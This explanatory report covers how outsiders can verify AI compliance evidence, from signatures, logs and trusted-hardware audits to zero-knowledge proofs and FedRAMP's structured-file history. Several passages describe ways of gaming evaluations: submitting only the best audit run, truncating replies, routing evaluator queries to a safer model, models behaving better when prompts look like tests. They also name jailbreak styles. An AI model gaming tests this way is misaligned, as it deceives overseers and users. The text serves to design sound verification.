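This would be an ideal entry for a machine-readable file because it is a single number that any laboratory can calculate without deciding what "serious help" means. Developers would need to use the same hidden text and correct for differences in how their models split text into tokens, but they could settle these technical matters.

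The weakness of such a limit is that a model can become more capable without predicting text any better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can improve its planning and tool use while its perplexity on ordinary text stays the same. A laboratory that had reached the agreed figure could keep improving its model this way without exceeding the limit.

Perplexity is also weak evidence about biological weapons in particular. Two models with the same perplexity on general text could differ greatly in how well they guide a novice through laboratory work, for instance because one developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. Perplexity might serve as a common trigger for all developers to run their more expensive tests, but it can't replace the novice trial or the argument built on that trial.

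Outsiders can map a threshold, whether it is a number or a description, only if its author publishes it. If a government tested models against secret criteria, nobody outside the process could link those criteria to SB 53, the EU code or a company's policy. A crosswalk should then mark the government's column "unpublished" instead of "no relationship", because some of the tests might be the same as those developers already run.

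## How an outsider can check a submitted claim

A bank receives the credit company's results file, which gives an approval ratio of 0.85 between women and men for version 4.2 of the model. The bank can ask five questions about the file to decide how much it can rely on that figure.

| Question | Main tools | What a pass proves | A false claim that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file well formed? | Schema check | The required fields are there, in the right format | A ratio that somebody made up |
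| Is it unaltered and from the stated author? | Hash, digital signature, public log | The holder of the company's key signed exactly this file | A made-up ratio that the company signed |
| Does it concern the deployed model? | Model signing, signed build records | The company tested the same files that it delivered | A ratio measured with a different cut-off score |
| Was the test computed as stated? | Trusted hardware, cryptographic proof, a rerun | This program produced this result from this model and these data | A ratio "between the sexes" that really compares marital statuses |
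| Does the result support the claim? | Expert judgement, monitoring | Reviewers found the argument sound on that date | A claim about today's applicants based on last year's |

A program can answer the first two in under a second. The last may take an expert weeks.

### Is the file well formed?

A schema check catches missing fields but not wrong values. The results files of Cilla Ugarte and colleagues passed it despite the inconsistent gender figures.

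The check is also weaker for AI evidence than for ordinary security evidence. The 16 AI properties are not part of NIST's schema, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues note that OSCAL software ignores properties it doesn't recognise. This keeps the extended files compatible with older tools, but a standard validator won't flag a misspelled or missing `threshold`. The bank therefore needs its own rules, such as requiring a threshold for every fairness result. Even then, a company could pass by entering plausible numbers for a test it never ran.

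### Is it unaltered, and who signed it?

SHA-256 is a common method for calculating hashes, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. If someone changes the company's age ratio in the file from 0.70 to 0.80, the bank can detect the change by calculating the file's hash and comparing it with the one the company provided. But if the hash arrived with the file, whoever altered the file could have replaced the hash too.

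A digital signature closes this gap. The company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.

1. The company's software hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
2. The bank hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
3. The bank confirms that the public key belongs to the company, usually with a certificate from an organisation it trusts.

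The signature will also pass the check if a thief signed with the company's key. And a company can sign two versions of its results, keeping one that includes the failed age test and sending the bank one that omits it.

Public logs make this riskier. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has designed an architecture for such logs called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The company signs a statement about its evidence. The statement can contain the file's hash instead of the file. The log's operator checks the statement against published registration rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. The company sends the statement and the receipt to the bank, which can verify both without contacting the operator.

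Such a log is "append-only", meaning that nobody can remove or edit an old entry unnoticed. Typically, the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the top hash, remains. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could detect it. The receipts stay short as the log grows. In a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20), 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that an entry is in the log.

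The credit company could show that it set its threshold before the test by registering its assessment plan in a log, with the minimum ratio of 0.80, and adding the results later. The log would prove which entry came first, but not whether the company had done a private trial run before registering the plan. The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different customers, so independent monitors have to compare the top codes they receive.

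### Does it describe the deployed model?

A model consists of files, mainly its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its settings. Model-signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. A bank that receives the files can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the manifest to find any file that someone has replaced. The bank can connect the test results to the delivered model only if the results file lists the same hashes.

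The open-source framework in-toto extends this to the whole production process. The company first signs a layout that lists the steps and who may sign for each. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record containing hashes of the step's inputs and outputs.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Past loans, training code | Model 4.2 | The training server |
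| Testing | Model 4.2, test applications, test code | Results file | The test team |
| Release | Model 4.2, results file | Package for the banks | The release manager |

The bank's software checks that the right people signed, and that the trained model is the same one that was tested and packaged. If an engineer retrained the model after the test, the hashes would no longer match. An attacker who controlled the training server could still sign a false record of what happened there.

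Decisions can differ even when the files are identical. If a bank raises the cut-off score, it approves fewer men and women, and the ratio between them changes, but the model's hash stays the same. The signed test record should therefore include the cut-off.

Customers who use a large language model over the internet don't receive its files. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money at their expense. It could switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, shorten the context, or reuse an answer to a similar question. Customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. They need evidence attached to the answer itself, because a signature on the model in the provider's storage doesn't show that this model wrote the answer.

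### Testing a secret model on trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an environment to test a confidential model with confidential questions:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
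2. The environment starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the chip maker's signature and compare the program's hash with the published one. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor the test, so that only this environment can read them.
4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result.
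5. The chip signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. This record, called an attestation, goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later sends a prompt, an environment loads the model only if its hash matches the logged one, and returns the answer with an attestation that links it to the audit.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. The article's lower figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors outside a trusted environment, compared with a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times on GPUs with a trusted environment built in.

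To fit the model into memory, they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The environment can attest that the compressed model came from the full model, and they suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's audit. But a safety result for one version may not hold for the other. In their own results, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9 per cent.

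A developer could also run an audit several times and submit only the best result. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent of cases on three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to random sampling. A developer that controls the computer's network connection could hold back the two worse results. To prevent this, the log should record the start of every audit as well as the end.

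All of this depends on the chip maker, in this case Amazon. Song objects that attestation merely moves trust to the maker's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to eavesdropping. Song also objects that it ties the method to particular processors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a forged result, but a flaw in any one chip could leak the model.

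### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The reader relies on mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions rather than on a chip.

These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers r, calculates A × (B × r), and compares the result with C × r. The two always agree if C is correct, and they differ for nearly every choice of r if even one entry of C is wrong. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual method of calculating A × B takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes 75 million.

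Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this check that don't require the checker to have the matrices. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights, as a hash would. It then runs the model and proves that every step followed from those weights and the prompt. The random numbers used in the checks come from a hash of the proof so far, so the provider can't choose them to its advantage, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

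Progress in 2026 was rapid. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) reported measurements on small parts of a model and projected that a proof for GPT-2, a 2019 model, would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg had proved complete replies from a model with about 32 billion parameters (*Sable*, 2026). Solberg also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token.

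The oldest entry in the table is zkLLM, a system from 2024. Its running time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches | Yes |
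| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time for spot checks | Designed to, though part of the secrecy proof is unfinished |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proving all the replies in a safety test with 500 replies of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. The proofs would fill about 66 gigabytes, and one processor core could check them in under three hours. An audit could afford this, but proving every reply of a live service would be less affordable because proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

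Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or 40 tests of 500 replies, would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable's current version for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but proves less about each reply. By default it checks one token, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. In a safety test, a developer could exploit this by cutting off an answer just before it became dangerous.

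The two systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the order of the additions. A proof needs exact results, so Solberg converted the model to whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. Converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A provider that tests the converted model and deploys the original has tested a different model from the one it deploys, just as if it had tested a compressed version.

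Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation, with an allowance for rounding. Its default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song chose the default to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, which affects the entire reply. The default suits safety tests less well. If a model reasons for 500 tokens and then gives a one-letter answer, a developer that changes the letter alters 0.2 per cent of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee.

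*Towards Verifiable AI* describes an even lighter method, which takes milliseconds and produces files of about 3.4 megabytes. The method opens only the values along a path through the network, and the file includes the weights on that path.

Developers can also prove parts of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 15.7 seconds for a 512-token sample with a 0.125-billion-parameter model, and 130.6 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could support the signed in-toto training record, though 512 tokens are a tiny fraction of a training run.

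None of these systems determines whether a company complies with the law. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) treats proofs as material that auditors use to make that judgment, and finds them best suited to on-demand audits.

### Rerunning the test and inspecting the company

An outside evaluator can also repeat the test. The credit model gives the same application the same score every time, so a rerun on the same data should reproduce the approval rates of 60 and 51 per cent exactly. A language model's answers vary, so its results are harder to compare. If a developer reports 62 per cent on 500 questions and the evaluator gets 59, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 500) = 0.031, so chance could easily explain the three-point gap. A result of 50 per cent would be almost four standard errors away and would need another explanation.

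The evaluator can expose a model that has memorised the published questions by writing new ones, which a proof of the developer's own test doesn't include. But if the developer recognises the evaluator's account, it could send those requests to a safer version of the model. Running the evaluator's questions on trusted hardware would prevent that.

Inspectors who visit the company can read the code and the data's documentation as well as check the calculation. They could find that the gender ratio of 0.818 in the German credit data was mislabelled, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed the figure. However, inspections are slow and depend on what the company shows its visitors.

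The credit model is small and an authority can obtain the data, so a rerun and an inspection are the obvious choice. Trusted hardware and proofs are more useful for a language model when the developer won't release the weights and the evaluator won't release the questions.

### Who may see the evidence

Under the AI Act, access depends on the reader's role. The rows for high-risk systems apply once those duties do.

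| Reader | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | The documentation and the training, validation and testing data; the source code only on a reasoned request, if documents and tests are not enough |
| Notified body, for products that need one | The documentation and data; the trained model if other ways of checking fall short |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | Documents on request, and access to the model for its own evaluations, in which outside experts can help |
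| A bank that uses the system | The instructions for use, plus whatever its contract adds |
| The public | An entry in an EU database, which describes the system but doesn't include the test report |

Article 78 requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they see. The public must therefore rely on the authorities for most of the checks in this section, and a bank that wants the results file has to ask for it in the contract.

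*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* points out that an applicant or an appeal board has different needs from a safety regulator. A woman whose loan application is rejected gains little from an average over thousands of applications. She would want to know whether the lender used the approved model and cut-off on her application.

Developers can commit to evidence without publishing it. Before testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a developer could put a hash of the questions in a public log and show the questions only to a few reviewers, who could confirm that nobody had changed them since. For short secrets, such as a single score, the developer should add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matches. The public would still have to trust the reviewers on whether the questions were any good.

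### Evidence of things that never happened

Much compliance evidence concerns people, such as the minutes of a risk committee or a signed review, and no program can recompute a meeting.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the American start-up Delve of selling false evidence of this kind. Delve offered AI agents that automatically collect evidence from a customer's systems, and it reportedly had more than 1,000 clients (Curry, 2026, *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*). DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company gave its customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and that their audit reports were identical and falsely claimed independent verification. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer was a former client and also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells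 for dubious foreign firms.

Delve's founders deny this, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to an account on Infinity Compliance's site, Delve describes itself as a software platform that connects customers with independent auditors, and maintains that it has never signed an audit report. The same account reports that one founder apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and promised a new network of auditors and free repeat audits. Curry and The Tech report the accusations but do not independently confirm that anyone fabricated evidence.

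If an auditor signed a report on a test that never took place, the report would still pass the schema check and have a valid signature and log entry. To guard against this, a bank can contact the auditor directly, ask for the original records behind a few entries, and speak to someone who attended the meeting. Structured files help with one of the alleged problems, because software can compare hundreds of reports and find suspicious repetition. The comparison should focus on details that ought to differ between companies, such as dates, samples and exceptions, since honest auditors also reuse standard wording.

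### Does the result support the claim?

Suppose trusted hardware confirms that a chatbot answered 500 test prompts without giving any dangerous instructions. If the trials were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows for up to about 6,000 failures a day if users send a million similar prompts daily. Real users may also ask in ways the test doesn't cover, and the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. The result supports the claim that the chatbot rarely fails on prompts like these, but not the broader claim that it is "safe", which a sales page might make.

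On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). A non-profit organisation estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days. It could do this without access to the model because the images were on a social network. But it did not assess consent, so the figure doesn't show how many of the images depicted people who had not agreed to them.

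### How evidence goes out of date

A correct result can stop supporting a claim even if nobody changes the model. NIST argued in June 2026 that organisations should stop treating AI security as "one and done". It recommends that they have teams constantly look for prompts that get past the safeguards, continuously update their systems to block those prompts, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

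NIST bases this on a proof by one of its scientists. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, treating a chatbot's safeguards as a checker that confirms a statement when it receives a valid proof. The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the banned prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, some of these are true, because there are infinitely many banned prompts and only finitely many programs of up to n bits. Suppose the checker could confirm one for a large n. A program could then search through all banned prompts and all proofs until the checker confirmed such a statement, and output the prompt x. This program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n (20 bits for a million), plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of its code, so it would be shorter than n bits. This contradicts the confirmed statement,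 so the checker can never confirm one when n is large.

NIST's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that some prompt will always get past any finite set of safeguards, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs and has nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose a company bans every prompt that contains the letter "e". A one-line filter can enforce this ban perfectly, even though the theorem applies to that filter too. For real chatbots, which limit prompt length, a complete list of banned prompts exists in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test all possible prompts, but that is a practical limit.

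Monitoring is justified on practical grounds even without the theorem. Attackers keep finding new ways to exploit the ambiguity of language, and Vassilev describes several, including role-play, conversations that escalate gradually, and words drawn with keyboard symbols. A test of a chatbot's filters covers only the attacks the testers knew about at the time. The test report should list those attacks so that a reader can see whether a newer one is missing.

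The credit model accepts no prompts, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Its evidence goes out of date because the applicants change. If the approval rate for women fell from 51 to 47 per cent while the rate for men stayed at 60, the ratio would drop from 0.85 to 0.78, below the minimum. With 1,000 applications from women, a four-point fall is about two and a half standard errors, so the company would probably notice it. With 100 applications, it is less than one standard error and would look like chance. A bank with few applicants may therefore have to combine several months of data, or several banks could pool theirs.

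The checking tools can also become less reliable over time. If researchers find a flaw in a trusted chip, a forger may be able to produce attestations that look genuine. Attestations that entered a public log before anyone could have exploited the flaw remain more credible than later ones. Nobody can delete an entry from such a log, so a company that discovers a mistake in its bias report has to add a second statement withdrawing the first. The old report's signature and receipt will still pass every check, so the bank's software should also search the log for a withdrawal.

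## What happened when US cloud security asked for machine-readable evidence

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that US federal agencies use. It helped NIST start OSCAL, so advocates of structured evidence for AI cite it as a precedent. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, for example, give OSCAL's adoption through FedRAMP as one reason to extend the format to AI, and state that FedRAMP "mandates OSCAL for all cloud service authorizations".

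In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 traditional authorisations, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. The rules in force since July 2026 require simpler structured files and leave OSCAL optional in some cases. FedRAMP is still a useful precedent because it shows what companies did when they could choose a format and how they reacted when the government proposed to limit that choice.

### Ten years of OSCAL at FedRAMP

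In FedRAMP's traditional process, called Rev5, a cloud provider writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each control from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Such a plan is 800 to 1,000 pages or more, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025). An independent assessor audits the controls, and a federal agency decides whether to use the service.

When NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans in 1990, it could not tell whether they were real planning tools "or only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP quotes this passage in RFC-0024, its January 2026 request for comment on machine-readable files, and adds that current FedRAMP security plans are at best a small improvement on a template NIST published in 1998.

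FedRAMP dates the start of its work with NIST on OSCAL to 2016, but the OSCAL Foundation's workshop slides, *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), date it to 2018. The slides show that providers submitted some OSCAL files before 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 or 2018 | FedRAMP and NIST begin work on OSCAL |
| 2021 | NIST releases OSCAL 1.0.0 |
| 2022 | FedRAMP receives its first OSCAL submissions |
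| 2024 | FedRAMP makes a "Fresh Start" on OSCAL, in the OSCAL Foundation's words |
| 2025 | FedRAMP's OSCAL work is "Shut Down", according to the same slides; no traditional submission uses the format |
| 13 January 2026 | RFC-0024 proposes compulsory machine-readable packages |
| 25 March 2026 | FedRAMP scales the proposal back |
| 4 July 2026 | The Consolidated Rules for 2026 take effect |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone, with some later deadlines |
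| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |

FedRAMP became much faster during this period, but OSCAL can't explain the improvement because nobody was submitting it. FedRAMP (2025) says that final authorisation took more than a year, and sometimes almost two, at the start of the 2025 financial year. By June 2025, it reported taking 30 days or less from submission to authorisation. The two figures may not measure exactly the same stage.

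### The proposal and the objections

Under RFC-0024, FedRAMP would have refused any new Rev5 package after 30 September 2026 unless it was in an approved machine-readable format. Providers that already had a certification would have had to convert their packages at their next annual assessment, and those that had not converted by 30 September 2027 would have lost their certification. FedRAMP also planned to review structured packages first and to extend its target for reviewing the others from 30 days to 90.

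Even this proposal allowed formats other than OSCAL. FedRAMP would have approved any public format that at least five certified providers agreed to use and maintain, and it encouraged companies to invent a replacement for OSCAL if they needed one. It argued that a single format was unnecessary because software can convert one structured format into another. Conversion can transfer the contents of each field, but it can't reconcile two companies' different definitions of the same field.

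FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) reports that a large majority of the comments expressed deep concern about complexity and that nearly everyone asked for more time. FedRAMP therefore decided to require comprehensive machine-readable data only for Class D, the highest of its four classes. Providers in the other classes would supply some machine-readable data and write the rest as semi-structured text, though no longer in Word or Excel.

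FedRAMP also declined to build software that would help providers produce the files. It estimated that building the software would take several years and at least three to five times its budget. It left the task to industry and named the OSCAL Foundation as an informal partner.

### What the rules require now

The Consolidated Rules replace the Word and Excel templates with "simplified JSON documents or (in some cases) optional OSCAL" (FedRAMP, *What's Changing in 2026*). OSCAL files can also use JSON, so the two options differ in their schemas. FedRAMP (2026) describes its own schemas as lightweight and flexible, so that they set a minimum providers can build on.

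The main new document is the Security Decision Record, which providers in Classes B, C and D must supply in JSON and in a human-readable form. For each applicable rule, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires an explanation of how the provider follows it, the provider's own checks, and an independent assessor's checks. At its top level, FedRAMP's schema requires only two entries, a link to an overview of the service and the list of rules. A program can therefore find every rule that has no explanation, but someone still has to read and judge the explanations.

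The rules also abolish two of the documents OSCAL was designed to hold. The Security Decision Record and the overview replace the system security plan, and a list of "accepted weaknesses" replaces the plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP dropped the plan of action because providers mostly used it to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time. The software by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues still writes one whenever an AI control fails. If a credit company used such a plan to track its age gap, the item could also stay open for years unless somebody enforced the deadline.

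SP 800-53 leaves many values blank. FedRAMP used to fill in most of them for everyone, but it has now removed the vast majority of the values it set. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that providers had come to treat the minimums as maximums. If FedRAMP required an action every 30 days, providers promised it every 30 days, even if their commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP gives no figures for how often this happened, but the incentive is plausible and would apply equally to other thresholds, such as a minimum approval ratio of 0.80.

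Without common values, agencies have to compare the values each provider chose. GAO had found that state agencies struggled with values that differed between federal rulebooks, and now the values may differ between providers instead. Structured files make this comparison easier because they must include each value, and software can show the values side by side.

### From written explanations to automatic checks

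In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a second route to certification, called 20x. Providers show that they meet a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, using automatic checks where possible, instead of explaining hundreds of controls in prose. One indicator in the first pilot required providers to configure all their information resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic. A program can read the network settings every day and report any resource that doesn't comply.

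Teuscher counted 51 such requirements in seven groups, and FedRAMP wanted automatic validation for more than 80 per cent of them. The list later grew to 60 indicators, then shrank to 46 in a preview of the final rules. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) shows that ten of the 14 removed indicators became ordinary rules. FedRAMP also merged four indicators on training into one and folded another, on multifactor authentication, into a broader one. More than 150 rules apply in addition to the indicators, so the number of indicators is a poor measure of a provider's workload.

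FedRAMP ran two pilots before opening the route to everyone.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 |
| Security level | Low | Moderate |
| Who could take part | Any provider | Providers that had passed Phase 1, prioritised AI services, and tools for critical needs such as compliance |
| Submissions | 26 complete packages | 14 qualifying submissions |
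| Progress | 13 reviews finished during the phase | First group authorised on 6 March 2026, and six more services by 27 April |

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* attributes the backlog to unexpected demand and says a government shutdown made it worse. By the end of 2025, FedRAMP had authorised 12 of the 26 services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Providers could collect evidence automatically, but the government's reviewers still had to examine each package. FedRAMP had set few rules on presentation, and the submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing".

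According to FedRAMP's account of Phase 2, reviews were significantly faster when submitted files followed a consistent schema, clearly stated what would count as a failure, and briefly explained why each piece of evidence was there. It also helped to place assessors' comments beside the provider's own results and to have assessors review the code behind the automatic checks. Such a code review might have revealed that the gender ratio of 0.818 in the German credit data came from code that read marital status from the "gender" column.

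Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. For example, a provider's program might report that backups run every night. One assessor might accept the report, a second might read the program's code, and a third might restore a backup to see whether it works. All three could enter "verified" in the same field. FedRAMP concluded that assessors need more specific guidance.

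### Reusing earlier audits

FedRAMP found that no participant in Phase 1 was interested in actively reusing an existing assessment such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. Many cloud providers already have these reports, so this should have been an easy case for reuse.

By contrast, Teuscher, who led several of the submissions, calls his team's use of common controls across frameworks "extremely successful". The team adapted evidence and tools from earlier audits to the new indicators. The two accounts are compatible if FedRAMP was referring to the auditor's conclusions and Teuscher to the underlying records. A log of who has access to a system can support both a SOC 2 audit and a FedRAMP indicator, even if FedRAMP's assessor draws a new conclusion from it.

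FedRAMP has since made the conclusions reusable too. In January 2026, it proposed letting agencies try cloud services for low-risk purposes on the basis of existing outside assessments (FedRAMP, 2026). Class A, the new entry level, now builds on such an assessment, and SOC 2 is the first kind that FedRAMP accepts. Seven products had a 20x Class A certification by early November, as Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. This reuse became possible because FedRAMP decided which outside audits it would trust and for what purpose, not because of a shared file format.

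### How much work and time the pilots saved

Teuscher reports that one or two full-time engineers handled his team's process and pilot submission, using AI tools and building on previous audits. He concludes that 20x makes authorisation cheaper and faster, because a machine-readable file replaces the long plan and software gathers most of the evidence.

His report describes work he did himself, but it has no comparison group. It doesn't estimate how many hours his team would have needed under Rev5, and part of the preparation had already been done for earlier audits. He had also worked for a company that sells compliance software. Compliance software was the largest category of submissions in Phase 1, so many participants knew more about automating compliance than an ordinary cloud provider would.

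In its accounts of the two pilots, FedRAMP names practices that shortened reviews but doesn't say how many days they saved. Submissions opened on 30 May 2025 and FedRAMP granted the first pilot authorisations in late July, so the quickest reviews took at most about two months. That limit is longer than the 30 days FedRAMP reported for traditional packages in June, but the pilot's reviewers were learning a new method, and the 30 days exclude the months a provider spends writing its plan.

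Setting up the new route took longer. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot. The first full certification followed in August, more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced the programme. In the autumn the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification, which roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" level. Will reports that nearly 100 products had begun the process by then. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this.

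### Why providers did not use OSCAL

FedRAMP attributes OSCAL's failure to a "chicken or the egg problem" that persisted because nobody had to use the format. Agencies received no structured files, so they had no use for tools to read them, and without agencies using such tools, providers had little reason to produce the files. FedRAMP concluded that industry had to move first, even if software initially used the files only to generate traditional documents.

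Phase 1 of the pilot counts against that explanation. Participants had to supply machine-readable material, but none of them structured it in OSCAL, so requiring structured data would not have been enough to spread OSCAL. One possible reason is that OSCAL is organised around controls, which the pilot had replaced with new indicators. Participants would have had to express those indicators as an OSCAL catalogue before recording any results.

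The comments on RFC-0024 are good evidence that the transition is expensive, but weaker evidence that OSCAL itself is badly designed. Although they suggest that complexity was the obstacle, the concern FedRAMP describes was about moving years of manually written material to a modern system, which would be difficult in any format. Providers that had already paid for the old documents also had an interest in keeping them.

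In a May 2026 preview of its rules, FedRAMP told agencies to make sure that their compliance tools could produce and read both OSCAL and JSON, which suggests that most agencies lacked tools that could. This requirement is the closest that FedRAMP's recent rules come to an OSCAL mandate, and it applied to the agencies that read the evidence, not the companies that supply it.

In its history of the effort, the OSCAL Foundation blames FedRAMP. A provider that had invested in OSCAL after 2022 would have seen FedRAMP start over in 2024 and shut the work down in 2025. The foundation promotes OSCAL, so it has a reason to blame FedRAMP, and FedRAMP has a reason to blame industry. But FedRAMP admits that it promised automation for years and didn't deliver it.

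These explanations reinforce each other. A provider that used OSCAL had to pay for the conversion, while FedRAMP and the agencies still reviewed documents by hand. The evidence will improve from 2027, when Rev5 providers will have to submit structured files and some will be able to choose between FedRAMP's simple JSON and OSCAL. If they choose the simple JSON even when agencies can read both, OSCAL's complexity will look like the main explanation.

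### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several AI services already have FedRAMP certifications. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B certification. These certifications concern the security of the cloud service, so they show an agency how the provider protects its data, but not whether the model gives accurate answers or helps someone plan an attack.

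FedRAMP's method works best for facts that software can read directly from a system. In RFC-0024, FedRAMP calls such data "deterministic telemetry" and defines it as a factual and reproducible observation of a system's state, configuration or behaviour. Suppose a program checks all 4,000 of a provider's storage folders and finds three open to the public. That count is exact, and engineers can close the three folders and run the program again to confirm that none is open.

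Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 4,000 dangerous prompts and gets three harmful answers. The failure rate is 0.075 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.22 per cent if the trials are independent. That interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the developer blocks the three prompts and gets no failures on a second run, the developer has learned very little about the prompts that were never tried.

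FedRAMP's definition would also exclude many AI evaluations, because it rules out probabilistic inferences and the output of generative models. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and FedRAMP would not count those grades as a factual record. The exclusion makes sense for a firewall setting, which a program can look up. But the alternative for grading a chatbot's answers is usually a human, who also makes mistakes, so an AI scheme would do better to accept model grading and require developers to report its measured error rate.

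The credit company's model falls between these cases. For last year's applications, its ratio of 0.85 is as factual as a network setting, because a rerun reproduces it exactly, but for next year's applicants it is an estimate. All five credit-scoring controls that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote depend on sample data in this way.

The difference also affects how often measurement is useful. A Class C provider on the 20x route must keep daily figures for each indicator for up to a year, where available. A bank could do the same for the share of credit decisions that produced a log entry. But at a bank with few applicants, a daily approval ratio would mostly reflect chance, so the bank would still need to combine months of data.

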